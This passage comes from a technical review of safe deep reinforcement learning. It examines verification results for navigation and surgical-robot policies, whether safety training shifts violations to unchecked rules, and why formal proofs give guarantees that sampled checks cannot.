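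None of the means is zero, and an average can hide large differences between runs. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021) compared successful policies trained from different random starting points. For one rule, policies from one starting point had a violation value of about 9.3% and policies from another had none, although both earned similar rewards.

More training doesn't reliably help either. In their 2020 study, Corsi and colleagues tracked the share of the checked regions in which a navigation policy was safe. That share dropped after many successful rounds of training, while the agent still seemed to have solved the task, judging by its success rate. Amir and colleagues saved each of their policies at five points in training and looked for any that learned to avoid turning in endless circles and later forgot. They found 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with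 a simpler algorithm called Reinforce, and one with PPO, which clips its updates.

### Do violations move to unchecked rules?

Training a policy to obey some rules might lead it to break others more often. The tissue-retraction study comes closest to testing this. Pore and colleagues trained three more policies, each with a penalty for breaking only some of the eleven rules, and then verified each policy against all eleven. The averages below come from their figures for the individual rules.

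| Rules used in training | Violations on those rules | Violations on the other rules | The same other rules, policy with no safety training | Worst of the other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 0% | 20.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
| Next three | 4.8% | 25.2% | 23.2% | 100% |
| Last five | 0.3% | 27.7% | 35.2% | 86.7% |

Pore and colleagues write that the policies never broke the rules they trained on. Their table shows two exceptions, of 14.3% and 1.6%, but the policies still broke the other rules far more often. The researchers suggest that policies may compensate for obeying one set of rules by behaving unsafely under another, and say this needs more investigation.

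Some of the individual figures fit that idea. The policy with no safety training never broke one particular limit on lifting the tissue, while the policy trained on the first three rules broke it on 49.2% of the region. On another rule, violations rose from 29.8% to 100%. But violations of other unchecked rules fell just as sharply, in one case from 75% to zero. The average across all the unchecked rules fell for two of the policies and rose slightly for the third. So the training seems to have shifted violations from some unchecked rules to others more than it increased them overall.

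It may not even have caused the reshuffling. Halfway through training, the policy trained on all eleven rules broke two of them throughout their entire regions. Its average was 39.3%, compared with 27.0% for the policy with no safety training. If figures can swing this much within one run, training one policy per set of rules isn't enough to show what caused a particular change.

In the colonoscopy study, Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 policies and verified the 300 most successful for each of two methods, ordinary PPO and LPPO with a limit on how long the capsule touched the wall. The table shows how many policies broke each rule on at least one input.

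| Method | Up | Down | Left | Right | Obeyed all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 300 | 246 | 80 | 167 | 0 |
| LPPO | 221 | 198 | 53 | 161 | 3 |

With both methods, the capsule reached the end of the colon in every test, so these failures could not be detected from the success rate. All the PPO policies broke the first rule, and the researchers suspect this was because the capsule seldom met the situation that rule covers in training.

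If obeying one rule were independent of obeying the others, about ten of the LPPO policies should have obeyed all four. Only three did, and a shortfall that large would happen by chance about once in a hundred times. More than ten would have been less surprising, since a policy that is safer overall should do better on every rule. A likely reason for the shortfall is that a policy that favours steering down will tend to obey the rule against steering up and break the rule against steering down. That would be a real trade-off, but it could exist without safety training, so the shortfall doesn't show that the cost limit moved violations from one rule to another.

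Displaced violations could also explain why policies in the CROP experiments had 84.9 collisions even though they obeyed their five hand-written rules almost everywhere. Their violation score in the new arena was 79.7, compared with 2.1 for policies trained with a fixed cost. But the violation score closely follows the number of collisions for every method in Marzari and colleagues' table, so it is hardly independent evidence.

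These studies show that good behaviour on the trained rules is a poor predictor of behaviour on the other rules, but none was designed to test whether displacement is the reason.

### With a proof at the end, and without one

The calculations about visited states and repeated decisions combine into a single limit. Over T decisions inside the region,

P(at least one violation) ≤ T · M · v.

A sound proof that the finished policy obeys the rule makes v exactly zero. The product is then zero too, however long the robot runs and however unevenly it visits the region. This holds even if training used a crude estimate, a badly chosen penalty or no safety signal at all. The best argument for relaxed checks during training is that they don't have to guarantee anything, because the proof does that later. They are worth using if they make the finished policy more likely to pass verification.

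On this view, the important figure is the share of trained policies that can be proved safe. For Amir and colleagues' collision rules, that share was 24 out of 260 with PPO, 4 out of 260 with Reinforce and none with DDQN. The exact checks of single decisions usually took seconds. An engineer using PPO could therefore train a few dozen policies, discard those that fail, and reasonably hope to keep at least one. The colonoscopy researchers did the same on a larger scale, and the LPPO policy in their navigation tests is one of the three that passed.

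Three policies passed with the cost limit and none passed without it, which is weak evidence that the limit helped. If the limit had made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in four. The counts for individual rules are stronger evidence, particularly the drop from 300 to 221 in the number of policies that broke the first rule.

Discarding policies that fail the final check works only if that check is sound. Amir and colleagues also searched for collisions with a gradient-based attack, which found only 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that the exact verifier had found. A proof stays valid however many policies are discarded, but a sampled check of many candidates can pass unsafe ones by luck. If each unsafe policy has a 1% chance of passing, about three out of 300 will pass, and the engineer cannot tell them from safe ones.

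Without a proof, v stays above zero and the other two factors matter again. For the robot whose states cover half the range of each input, M is 8,192. Limiting its risk to 1% over 1,000 decisions would require v to be below about one in 800 million, and confirming that with 99% confidence would take around 3.8 billion clean samples. Training used 10,000, which is several hundred thousand times too few. Robots trained with the check did collide less often in simulation, so it has some effect. But that result describes average behaviour in the arenas researchers tried, and it sets no limit on what a particular policy will do in a new one. An engineer who needs such a limit and cannot prove the policy safe would have to add a shield.

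It is still unclear how much the violation penalty helps produce policies that can be proved safe. The navigation studies report average violation, not how many policies reached zero. The average can fall from 2.93% to 1.01% without any more policies becoming provably safe, so these results don't show whether training against the sampled check produces safe policies more often than training with a fixed cost.
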